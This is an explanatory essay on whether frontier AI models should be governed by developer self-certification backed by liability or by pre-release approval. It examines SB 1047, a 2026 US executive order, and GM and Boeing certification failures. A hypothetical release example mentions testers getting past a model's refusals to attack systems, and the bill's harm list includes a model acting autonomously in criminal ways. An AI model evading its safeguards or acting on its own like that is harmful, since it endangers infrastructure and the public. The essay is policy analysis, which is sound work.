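# Self-certification backed by liability as a substitute for pre-release approval of AI models

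## What self-certification is and how it differs from approval

Self-certification is a form of regulation in which the maker of a product decides whether it meets a legal standard, records that decision in writing, and is held responsible later if the decision was false, careless or wrong. No authority has to agree first. For AI models, the main alternative is pre-release approval, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority consents. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have argued for several years over which of the two, or what mixture, should govern the most capable models.

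These are usually called frontier models, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The definition uses "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. A legislature therefore needs a criterion it can apply in advance. The common choice is a computing threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which the law covers a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold for its reporting duties at 10^26 operations. When *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed approving AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves types of aircraft, no model had yet reached that threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* treats computing power as a first filter only,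 since better data and algorithms can produce the same capabilities with less computing.

### One release under three regimes

Suppose a company has trained a model that is far better than its predecessor at finding security flaws in software. The model refuses most requests to attack real systems, but the company's testers got past the refusals once in a week of trying. The company wants to release it on Monday.

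Under approval, a company sends its test results to an authority, which may ask for more tests or set conditions. Releasing the model before the authority approves it is unlawful, even if the model is safe. The scheme in *Certified Safe* would start earlier, with a regulator authorizing the training run. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. Afterwards, the regulator would check the results against the list and issue a document stating the conditions of lawful use.

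Under self-certification, an officer of the company reads the same test results that an authority would review under an approval system, concludes that the model meets the standard in the law, and signs a document giving the reasons. The company can then release the model without waiting for an authority to read the document, which may happen that week, years later, or never. Under the first drafts of California's SB 1047, developers would have signed a similar document, called a "positive safety determination".

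Under liability alone, a company decides whether to release a model and doesn't have to write anything down. If a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital can sue, but its lawyers have to work out from emails and test logs what the company knew when it released the model.

*Certified Safe* recounts how American drug law moved from the last of these towards approval after a disaster. In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company developed a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, and 633 crates went out across the country. Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory found that it contained a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to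 submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse, and if it did not act, the drug could go on sale. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required proof that the drug works. Approval therefore comes in degrees, and an early, weak version can be quite close to self-certification with a waiting period.

### The five parts of a regime

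Five questions are enough to describe any of these arrangements and to compare one with another.

| | Approval | Self-certification | Liability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An authority | The developer | The developer |
| By what standard? | The authority's requirements | A legal standard that the developer applies to its own model | None in advance; a court works out later what the developer owed |
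| On what record? | The application and the authority's findings | A written determination with reasons | Whatever the developer happened to keep |
| Who checks? | The authority, before release | An authority, auditor or court, mostly after release | A court, if somebody sues |
| What does a wrong decision cost? | A penalty for releasing without consent; damages for harm if the law still allows suits | Penalties for a false or careless determination, and often damages for harm | Damages for harm |

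The word "self-certification" determines only the top row of the table. Developers may have to certify against a precise test or a general idea of what is reasonable. An outside auditor may review the file, or it may sit unread. These differences probably matter more in practice than the label.

### What a law can punish

Some rules apply before harm occurs, such as a ban on release without consent or a duty to test or file a report. Others, such as those that award damages, apply afterward. Self-certification combines both. The developer must make and sign its determination before release, but most of the consequences come later.

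A civil penalty is money a company pays to the government for breaking a rule. It requires no criminal conviction and usually no injured person. Damages go to whoever suffered the harm, and in most cases that person must prove negligence, meaning that the company didn't take precautions a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm however careful it was.

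Under either rule, the injured party must still prove causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the company's act or product, and that the link between them is close enough to count as a legal cause. This can be difficult with AI, because the criminal in the hospital example chose to attack and might have found the same flaw with a rival's model or by hand.

Liability of this kind makes risk more expensive for the developer but does not forbid the developer from taking it. *Certified Safe* claims that an American firm could, in 2024, train any model while "accepting any level of risk", and explains in a footnote that negligence liability only adds to what the risk costs the firm.

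Discussions of AI liability often run together three different wrongs, and the Monday release can illustrate each of them.

- **A false statement.** The officer signs a document according to which the testers never got past the refusals. They did, once. The statement is false on the day of signing, whether or not anyone ever comes to harm.
- **A broken procedure.** The company's published rules promise outside experts two weeks with every new model. They got three days, and the signed document admits as much. Every word in it is true, and the company has still broken its rules. California's SB 53 reaches this wrong, because it holds large developers to the safety rules they publish themselves.
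- **A harm although statement and procedure were sound.** The company ran every test it had promised and reported the results honestly. In June somebody invents a way around the refusals that no expert had thought of, and the hospital's network goes down.

A law may punish only one of these. If it covers only false statements, a company can lawfully release a dangerous model so long as it describes the model truthfully. If it covers only broken procedures, a company has a reason to promise little. In the June case, the hospital would probably lose a negligence claim, since the company did what a reasonable company would have done. Only strict liability would make the company pay. The law had a similar gap in the 1937 drug case. No law required a toxicity test, so Massengill broke no rule by skipping it. Prosecutors could charge the company only over the product's name, because an "elixir"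 was supposed to contain alcohol and this one contained none.

### The case for each side

Developers know more about their models than any official does. Advocates of self-certification conclude that developers should decide whether to release them, and decide quickly. *Certified Safe* argues that the same gap in knowledge is a reason to require approval, because a company that needs approval has to show the authority what it knows.

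*Certified Safe* also describes practical problems with approval. The regulator needs a complete list of what makes a model ready for release, and a reliable experiment for each item. Neither was in good shape in 2024, and the proposal's most urgent recommendations include starting the list and developing better evaluation techniques. The paper also counts delay and paperwork as a threat to American innovation. The lack of good tests seems a weaker argument for self-certification than it may look, because an officer who signs for a model has no better tests than a regulator would. An unresolved question tends to hold a model back under approval, but under self-certification the model can be released anyway.

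Some critics worry more about the power that approval gives to officials. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even a voluntary government review could turn into gatekeeping. He feared that it would favor established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

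However, the developer who decides whether to release a model also gains from releasing it. *Certified Safe* describes how a few firms get the rewards while everyone bears the risks, and how competition tempts those firms to skimp on safety. Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They suggested either an authority with the power to punish violations or a licensing system.

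A developer may also certify a model in good faith and be wrong. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection until after release. The threat of a penalty gives a company reason to look harder, but does little about dangers that even a careful search would miss. If the harm is large enough, the company may be unable to pay for it, a familiar problem with nuclear plants and oil wells. Some releases also can't be reversed. In 1937 the FDA's inspectors could collect the remaining 234 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide, but a developer cannot take back a model's open weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter once they are published.

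### Where the United States stands

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release such a model to "other trusted partners". These partners are selected early users, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the 30 days are counted back from a date earlier than public release. The original proposal was for 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing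 "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On paper, the developer decides whether to release a model. The order contains no safety standard that a model must meet, no duty to record a determination, and no penalty for releasing against official advice. Agencies can check a model only if the developer lets them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, a commentary from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, saw more value in the benchmark, as groundwork that a mandatory regime would need.

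The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Unnamed sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework was still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not determine, including which models it covers.

The process has been less voluntary in practice than the order's text suggests. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action on Fable as a ban on use by foreigners. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the public in effect lost access to both models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners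 at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for broad release. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, calls the result licensing that is voluntary "in name only". The two episodes show that the government can stop or delay a release when it chooses. It is harder to tell whether every frontier release now needs the government's approval while the framework remains secret.

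In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signers have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors provide an outside check, but each company still decides whether to release its models.

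Congress has not legislated, though some of the pressure to do so now comes from developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI asked in September for mandatory national rules requiring models to pass evaluations before deployment. Congress had three frontier AI bills before it in early December. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think this would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

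## Cars and aircraft, where makers have long certified their own products

Car makers in the United States have certified their own products since Congress chose that system in 1966. No federal official approves a new model before dealers sell it. For aircraft, the FAA must approve each design, but it lets the maker's own employees do much of the checking. Both systems have operated for decades, which no AI regime has, and prosecutors have documented a deadly failure in each in detail.

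### How a car gets to market

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for cars. More than 60 were in force when NHTSA (2020) published a notice on how certification works. The law requires each standard to be objective, so that compliance is determined by instrument measurements and doesn't depend on which laboratory runs the test. One standard, for example, limits how far a crash at up to 35 miles per hour may compress the chest of a belted dummy built like an average man.

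Section 30115 of title 49 of the United States Code, *Certification of compliance* (2020), then requires the maker to certify, on a label permanently fixed to the car, that the car meets every applicable standard. The maker may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. NHTSA accepts simulations or engineering analysis in place of the government's own test if the maker took reasonable care in concluding that the car would pass, and it may expect less of a small manufacturer than of a large one.

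A carmaker must take care in certifying that its cars meet the standards, and the cars must also actually meet them. If a maker checks a car thoroughly but wrongly concludes that it complies, the certificate was honest, but the car is still illegal to sell and the maker has to fix it. An AI law that required only care in certifying would leave out the duty to comply.

The government checks vehicles after their makers have certified them. NHTSA has tested a sample of vehicles and equipment every year since 1968, according to *OVSC Mission*, its description of the testing program. It buys the cars from ordinary dealerships, to test what a customer would get, and sends them to independent laboratories. When a car fails, the maker can examine it, review how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. If the agency's engineers still see a violation, the agency presses for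 a recall. A maker that refuses gets a public hearing, after which the head of the agency makes a final decision.

A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous flaw. A separate NHTSA office looks for such defects in complaints from drivers and in reports that makers must file on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. A maker that discovers a safety defect has five days to tell the agency. The maker then recalls the cars, either on its own or because NHTSA orders it to. According to the car-buying site Edmunds, the maker must notify every registered owner by mail and repair the car for free.

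Makers that break these rules face civil penalties, and people injured by a defect can sue. They can sue even if the car meets the federal standards, because section 30103 of the same title preserves liability at common law.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) left a defective ignition switch in its cars for more than a decade. The switch turned too easily, so it could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. That shut down the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags.

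GM's engineers knew of the ignition switch's weakness before production began in 2002, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, from September 2015. A prototype had failed to meet the company's specification, and the engineer in charge approved it anyway. In 2004 and 2005, after customers and journalists had experienced sudden stalls, GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. By the spring of 2012, some of its investigators, supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could stop airbags from deploying and of several fatal crashes in which it might have done so. GM didn't tell NHTSA for about another 20 months.

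When GM announced the recall in February 2014, it had linked 13 deaths to the ignition switch. It later set up a compensation fund under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, who accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid out $594.5 million (CNNMoney, 2015). Feinberg rejected about 91% of applicants, including 349 claims for deaths, so the true toll is uncertain. Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* (2015) put it at at least 169.

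The $900 million in that headline went to the federal government to settle charges that GM had concealed facts from NHTSA and committed wire fraud, not that it had issued a false certificate. Prosecutors agreed to drop both charges if GM complied with the settlement for three years. NHTSA itself had fined GM $35 million in 2014, the most it could impose at the time, and Congress tripled the cap the following year. GM also announced that it would spend $575 million to settle most of the civil suits, and Reuters reported total costs of more than $2 billion. Prosecutors had not charged any GM employees when the company settled.

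Better keys for all 2.6 million cars would have cost less than $2.6 million. GM's eventual bill was several hundred times larger, yet that prospect did not change the decision in 2005. Liability can only deter a company from harms that somebody inside it expects. GM's engineers had concluded that the switch was not a safety problem, so they probably never weighed the price of a key against lawsuits over deaths.

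NHTSA missed the defect too. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) found that the agency had received data on the switch as early as 2003. In June 2007 GM gave the agency a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason the airbags had not deployed in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither noted the link. That November the agency's defects office considered an investigation, decided against it and did not document why.

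The office had eight people to screen about 330 complaints a day, and it set aside about 90% of them. It relied on what its director called the "honor system" for the makers' own reports. NHTSA had the power to inspect makers' records but had never used it. One maker left about 1,700 claims of death and injury out of its reports. Staff told the Inspector General that some makers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". Under self-certification, a government doesn't have to approve products in advance, but someone still has to review the evidence afterward, and NHTSA had too few people for that and had barely trained them.

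### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the FAA for each design, and each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get a type certificate, the maker has to show that the design meets every requirement, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA delegates many of these findings to units inside the larger makers, whose members act for the FAA while the company pays them.

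*Certified Safe*, written in 2024, calls this process "remarkably successful" and counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people who died in crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, aboard a type of aircraft the FAA had approved.

Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. They carried new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed MCAS for a rare high-speed maneuver and later extended it to low speeds, including those just after takeoff. Boeing admitted in a 2021 statement of facts that two of its technical pilots learned of the extension in 2016 and kept it from the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA staff who decide how much training pilots need for a new model. The group then removed MCAS from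 its report. According to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021), Boeing left essential details of the software out of the manuals and training materials, which probably made it harder for the crews to respond when the software misfired.

Boeing deceived the FAA's own employees, so the agency could have ended delegation altogether and still made the same mistake about training. Approval is supposed to make a company disclose what it knows, but Boeing disclosed only part of it, and the FAA approved the training on that basis. Prosecutors were able to charge Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because its employees had misled a federal agency during the approval process. The charge covers the deception but not the crashes.

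Boeing settled that charge in January 2021 for about $2.5 billion. According to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021), the settlement included $1.77 billion for the airlines that had bought the aircraft, $500 million for the families of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty was only about a tenth of the total, and the airlines received more than three times as much as the families.

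Congress rewrote the rules on delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf at the large makers, and managers there may not interfere with that work. Makers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It returned part of that job in September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

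The criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and that May the Justice Department determined that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms in December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) then required Boeing to pay a further $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety programs.

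Under the agreement, Boeing hires a consultant of its own choosing instead of an independent monitor. When the two-year term ends, Boeing's chief executive will certify to the government that the company has met its obligations, and a false certificate would be a crime. Prosecutors thus settled for more self-certification, backed by a penalty, after a failure of honest reporting.

The judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since it already had a signed confession. He still dismissed the case, because a court may not overrule a prosecutor who acts in good faith. The families lost their appeal in March 2026, and the appeals court refused to rehear them in May, according to the U.S. Department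 of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. A jury had earlier acquitted one of the technical pilots, who argued that he was a scapegoat.

### How an AI model compares

Cars suit self-certification because of conditions largely separate from the certificate itself. Makers can recall cars, and most can pay for the damage their cars cause. Defects tend to kill people in separate crashes that investigators can count. Someone other than the maker has also specified what a safe car must do in a test.

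AI models compare best with cars on ease of recall. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once, whereas GM had to write to owners and wait for them to bring in their cars. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model once it has been published.

The largest AI developers could probably pay for an accident on the scale of GM's ignition-switch defect, but a catastrophe could cost far more. Even car makers do not always remain liable for what they sold. GM went through bankruptcy in 2009. When Feinberg's fund closed, CNNMoney noted a court ruling that the reorganized company was not responsible for earlier accidents. In 2016, an appeals court largely lifted that protection for the ignition-switch claims.

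The comparison gets weaker when it comes to detecting defects. Regulators have many chances to notice a defect in a car. NHTSA missed several with the ignition switch, but further crashes kept providing new evidence. Some AI harms, such as fraud, also occur as small incidents that a developer or an agency could count. But if a criminal used a model to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. Failed attempts and minor incidents could serve as warnings, but only if developers look for them and report them more honestly than some car makers reported defects.

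AI differs most from cars and aircraft in its standards. *Certified Safe* found that AI lacks precise requirements and reliable tests, and without them a developer has nothing definite to certify against. NHTSA had a smaller version of this problem with driverless cars. One of its standards calls for a test in which a machine turns the steering wheel through an exact maneuver, and Google was planning a car with no steering wheel. In 2016 the agency told Google that a maker could not certify a car that the agency had no means of testing. It reversed itself in 2020, saying that a maker acting in good faith and with reasonable care may certify such a car even if nobody can run the official test.

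For those cars, then, the question is how carefully the maker acted rather than what a test measured, and the same would be true of almost everything a developer of frontier models certifies. NHTSA at least treats the gap in its standards as temporary. In September 2025 it announced plans to rewrite several of them for vehicles without manual controls.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more hopeful about borrowing from aviation. They argue that requirements like those in DO-178C, a standard under which developers of aircraft software document and trace their work throughout the software's life, have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. The 737 MAX is a reason for some caution about relying on documentation, since the FAA decided what training pilots needed using documents that omitted key information.

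Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary AI standards already matter in American negligence law. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost, and the court held that the tug's owner had breached the duty of care. A court could similarly judge an AI developer by the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), even though no law requires developers to follow it. Developers would then be held to a standard they had not written themselves. The standard would be loose, because the NIST framework describes how an organization should manage risk but sets no limit that a laboratory could check, such as the one for a crash-test dummy's chest.

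## The first drafts of SB 1047 and the positive safety determination

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. Under the bill, AI developers would certify their own models, although there was no standard way to test a model's safety. A developer that judged its model incapable of causing a disaster would make a "positive safety determination" and be exempt from most of the bill's other duties. An Assembly committee removed this arrangement in June.

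### What a developer had to rule out

To make the determination, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes that other people might make to the finished model, such as training it further, connecting it to tools or removing its safeguards.

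A capability was hazardous if someone could use it to bring about any of the following, and if doing so would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
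- another threat to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill covered models trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, and any model likely to perform about as well. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing (2024) quoted Wiener's explanation of the choice. He argued that the largest existing models had probably used about a tenth as much computing, and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation without testing.

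### One model under the February draft

In the earlier example, a company's new model is far better than its predecessor at finding security flaws. Before training that model, the company must decide whether it can make a positive safety determination, because the training run will use more than 10^26 operations. In deciding, it must apply government guidance, industry best practices and any relevant safety standards.

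The draft contains a shortcut for weaker models. A developer may make the determination if its model will score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a smaller model that plainly lacks hazardous capabilities or another model that already has a determination. This company expects record scores, so it can't use the shortcut. It also can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has little basis for ruling out a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage.

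The company may train the model anyway, but it must first protect the model's weights against sophisticated attackers and be able to shut the model down promptly. It must also write a safety and security protocol, specific enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and send a copy to the state. It must not begin training if an unreasonable risk remains that someone, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

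After training, the company tests the model and decides again whether it can make the determination. The model's refusals to attack real systems are weak evidence of safety, because the draft counts capabilities that appear only after experts have modified the model. If the tests satisfy the company, it sends the state a certificate with its reasons, methods and results. It has until 30 days after the model goes on sale to do so.

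If the tests don't satisfy the company, it can still release the model. It then needs reasonable safeguards against critical harms, and the model's refusals count among them. It must hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remains, but the company itself decides whether one does. Every year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, signs a certificate of compliance that describes the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol won't contain them. The company also has 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a model's sustained unsafe behavior that no user asked for.

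All this paperwork goes to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division can issue guidance, accredit auditors, publish anonymized incident reports and advise the attorney general about possible violations. The draft gives it no power to stop a release or audit a developer.

The attorney general must sue if there is reasonable cause to believe that a developer is breaking the law. A court can impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. It can also award damages to people who suffered harm and order the developer to shut the model down.

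### What a certificate was worth

A developer that made the determination before training avoided nearly all of these requirements. It needed no protocol, shutdown capability or annual certificate. It also did not have to test the finished model, because the draft required those tests only for models without a determination. It still had to report incidents, reconsider its precautions periodically and publish its prices.

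That meant a company could benefit from its own error. Suppose two companies plan identical models. One looks hard for dangerous capabilities, finds signs of one in its earlier models and accepts the full list of duties. The other looks less hard, concludes in good faith that it can exclude the possibility, and starts training with few further obligations. The second company has lower costs and probably reaches the market sooner. A company that did see warning signs could also talk itself into a convenient reading of "reasonably", since its own staff would be judging its product.

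The draft had a safeguard against this. An "unreasonable" determination did not release the developer from any obligations, so a company that relied on one would have been breaking the law all along. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, certain government bodies, or the testing organizations those bodies cited had identified it by the time of release. This would have caught a company that ignored what its rivals had found, but it would have been less effective for a model more capable than any other, because nobody else would yet have had a chance to discover its dangers.

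The draft required the Frontier Model Division to review annual certification reports, which only developers without a positive safety determination had to file. It did not require the division to review the determinations themselves, so errors in them could go unnoticed, and the companies claiming that their models were harmless would have had the least contact with the regulator. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It wanted the division to audit developers itself or to certify independent auditors.

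### How the wording changed

| Text of 2024 | Main changes to self-certification |
|---|---|
| February 7 | The developer must consider a positive safety determination before training, and certifies one under penalty of perjury |
| March 20 | A developer that reports a good-faith error and stops operating the model counts as compliant |
| April 16 | The determination becomes a "limited duty exemption"; perjury extends to the later certificates |
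| June 5 | "Reasonable assurance" replaces "reasonably exclude the possibility"; only training runs that cost more than $100 million count |
| June 20 | The exemption disappears |

Under the good-faith clause, which worked a little like a vehicle recall, a developer that had mistakenly certified a model in good faith had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training. It could not operate the model again until it had met the duties it had skipped. But a developer that had certified before training had no duty to test afterward, so it could easily miss the deadline. The bill also did not clearly withdraw a determination that was reasonable when made but turned out months later to be wrong, whereas a carmaker in that position has to fix the cars.

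The April 16 version of the California Legislature's bill replaced "shall determine" with "may determine". Developers no longer had to consider whether their models qualified, and those that never did took on the full duties. The attorney general could also now choose whether to sue. The same version renamed the bill the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The new name described what a developer received, while the old one had sounded like a finding that the model was safe.

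The same version made the certificates more consistent, as the Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested. In the California Legislature's April 8 text, perjury still applied only to the pre-training certificate, and the chief technology officer merely signed the annual one. From April 16, a knowingly false statement in any certificate would be a crime. The June 5 text also reworded the Frontier Model Division's task to cover certification reports generally, including those from developers claiming the exemption.

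### Objections and replies

Industry groups objected that developers could not meet the bill's requirement, because nobody can prove that a model lacks a capability. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce described a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to make the determination before training the model but could not make it without training the model.

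The Senate committee replied that this misread the bill. A developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. If it couldn't, it could still train the model under the list of duties. The committee expected most developers to be in that position.

This answers the catch-22, but proving a negative remains difficult, since even careful testers can miss a capability. "Reasonably exclude" required less than proof. The June 5 text made that explicit by adding that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", but it did not specify what level of assurance was enough. The Senate committee called the language "arguably overly vague", and the industry coalition wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its work on standards. The coalition had a fair point about the missing standards, but waiting would have left developers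 of the next generation of models with no duties under the bill.

Opponents also warned that honest engineers could go to jail for perjury. Perjury in California requires a person to willfully state as true something material that they know to be false. An engineer who accurately reports the tests and explains the conclusion does not commit perjury if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. A senior executive would sign the annual certificate, though the bill did not specify who should sign the others.

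The perjury threat seems, if anything, too narrow, because it covers only false statements, not careless testing or a sincere but optimistic view of what counts as reasonable. The division would have to look for those failings in the certificates, and the attorney general would have to sue over them.

Developers of open-weight models had a more serious complaint, because the bill made them account for other people's modifications and take reasonable steps to prevent harm from modified copies. The February draft defined a full shutdown as covering every copy in the control of "a person", which might have meant anyone who had downloaded the model. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, since a developer could not foresee or block every use.

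The Legislature conceded part of this. The June 5 text limited the shutdown duty to copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, and excluded copies under open licenses. It also stopped counting a retrained model as a version of the original if the retraining used more than 25% of the original computing power. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) narrowed the shutdown duty again, to copies the developer controls, and replaced the 25% cutoff with a fixed one of 3 × 10^25 operations.

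The Assembly committee doubted that its own cutoff for retraining would work. A developer would be responsible for retraining that used up to nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a model at the threshold, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The committee estimated from OpenAI's guidance that further training on about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that amount, could begin to change a model's behavior. To address the problem, it let the Frontier Model Division adjust the cutoff from 2027.

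The original definition was hard on open-weight developers, but it rightly made them consider what a model could do without its safeguards, since somebody will probably remove those once anyone can download the model. A developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities without safeguards could publish the weights with few further duties. Otherwise, it had to promise safeguards that it couldn't maintain on other people's computers.

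### Why the Assembly removed the exemption

The Senate passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly committee took up the bill on June 18, and its analysis described the limited duty exemption as a way for developers to "self-certify" that their models had no harmful capabilities. The committee's amendments removed the exemption.

One objection was that developers would have to assess a model before it existed, which the committee found confusing. It quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument, which the Senate committee had already answered. A certificate issued before training is little more than a forecast, but the bill also let developers claim the exemption after training, when they had a model to test. The committee could have kept that part.

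The other reason for removing the exemption was that the bill assumed models above the computing threshold were inherently risky, so the committee thought it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely. Yet the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be "completely harmless". *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a broadly sympathetic analysis on the forum LessWrong, argued that the removal was regrettable because it raised costs without improving safety. That is plausible for a company well behind its rivals, whose model would cross the threshold but be weaker than models already in wide use.

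The removal did, however, end the incentive to assess models less carefully, because every developer above the threshold now had to write a protocol and assess its model, whatever it expected to find. Requiring an outside auditor to confirm each exemption might have kept the savings for harmless models and still deterred self-serving interpretations. The committee instead required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing any covered model. The committee insisted that this was not a state licensing regime. No official would have had to approve a release, but a private auditor could have held one up.

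Until then, developers would still decide for themselves. They had to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm. The committee thought the instruction to "refrain" from an unreasonably risky release might not amount to a ban, so it replaced it with a plain prohibition. It also closed a loophole that could have let a developer escape most duties by copying its own model and calling the copy a derivative. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the version after the hearing to June 20 and the next to July 3. In August the Legislature replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, and in September the governor vetoed the bill.

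## Reasonable assurance and reasonable care in the final SB 1047

SB 1047 left the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 15, 2024, with its most important amendments since June. Developers would still assess their own models, decide whether to release them and sign a statement afterward. But they would now have to meet a standard of "reasonable care", which describes how a company behaves, instead of "reasonable assurance", which describes how good its evidence is. The new text came out on August 19, with further changes on August 22, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

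### What changed in August

The June wording below comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version sent to the governor.

| | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Must provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Must set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
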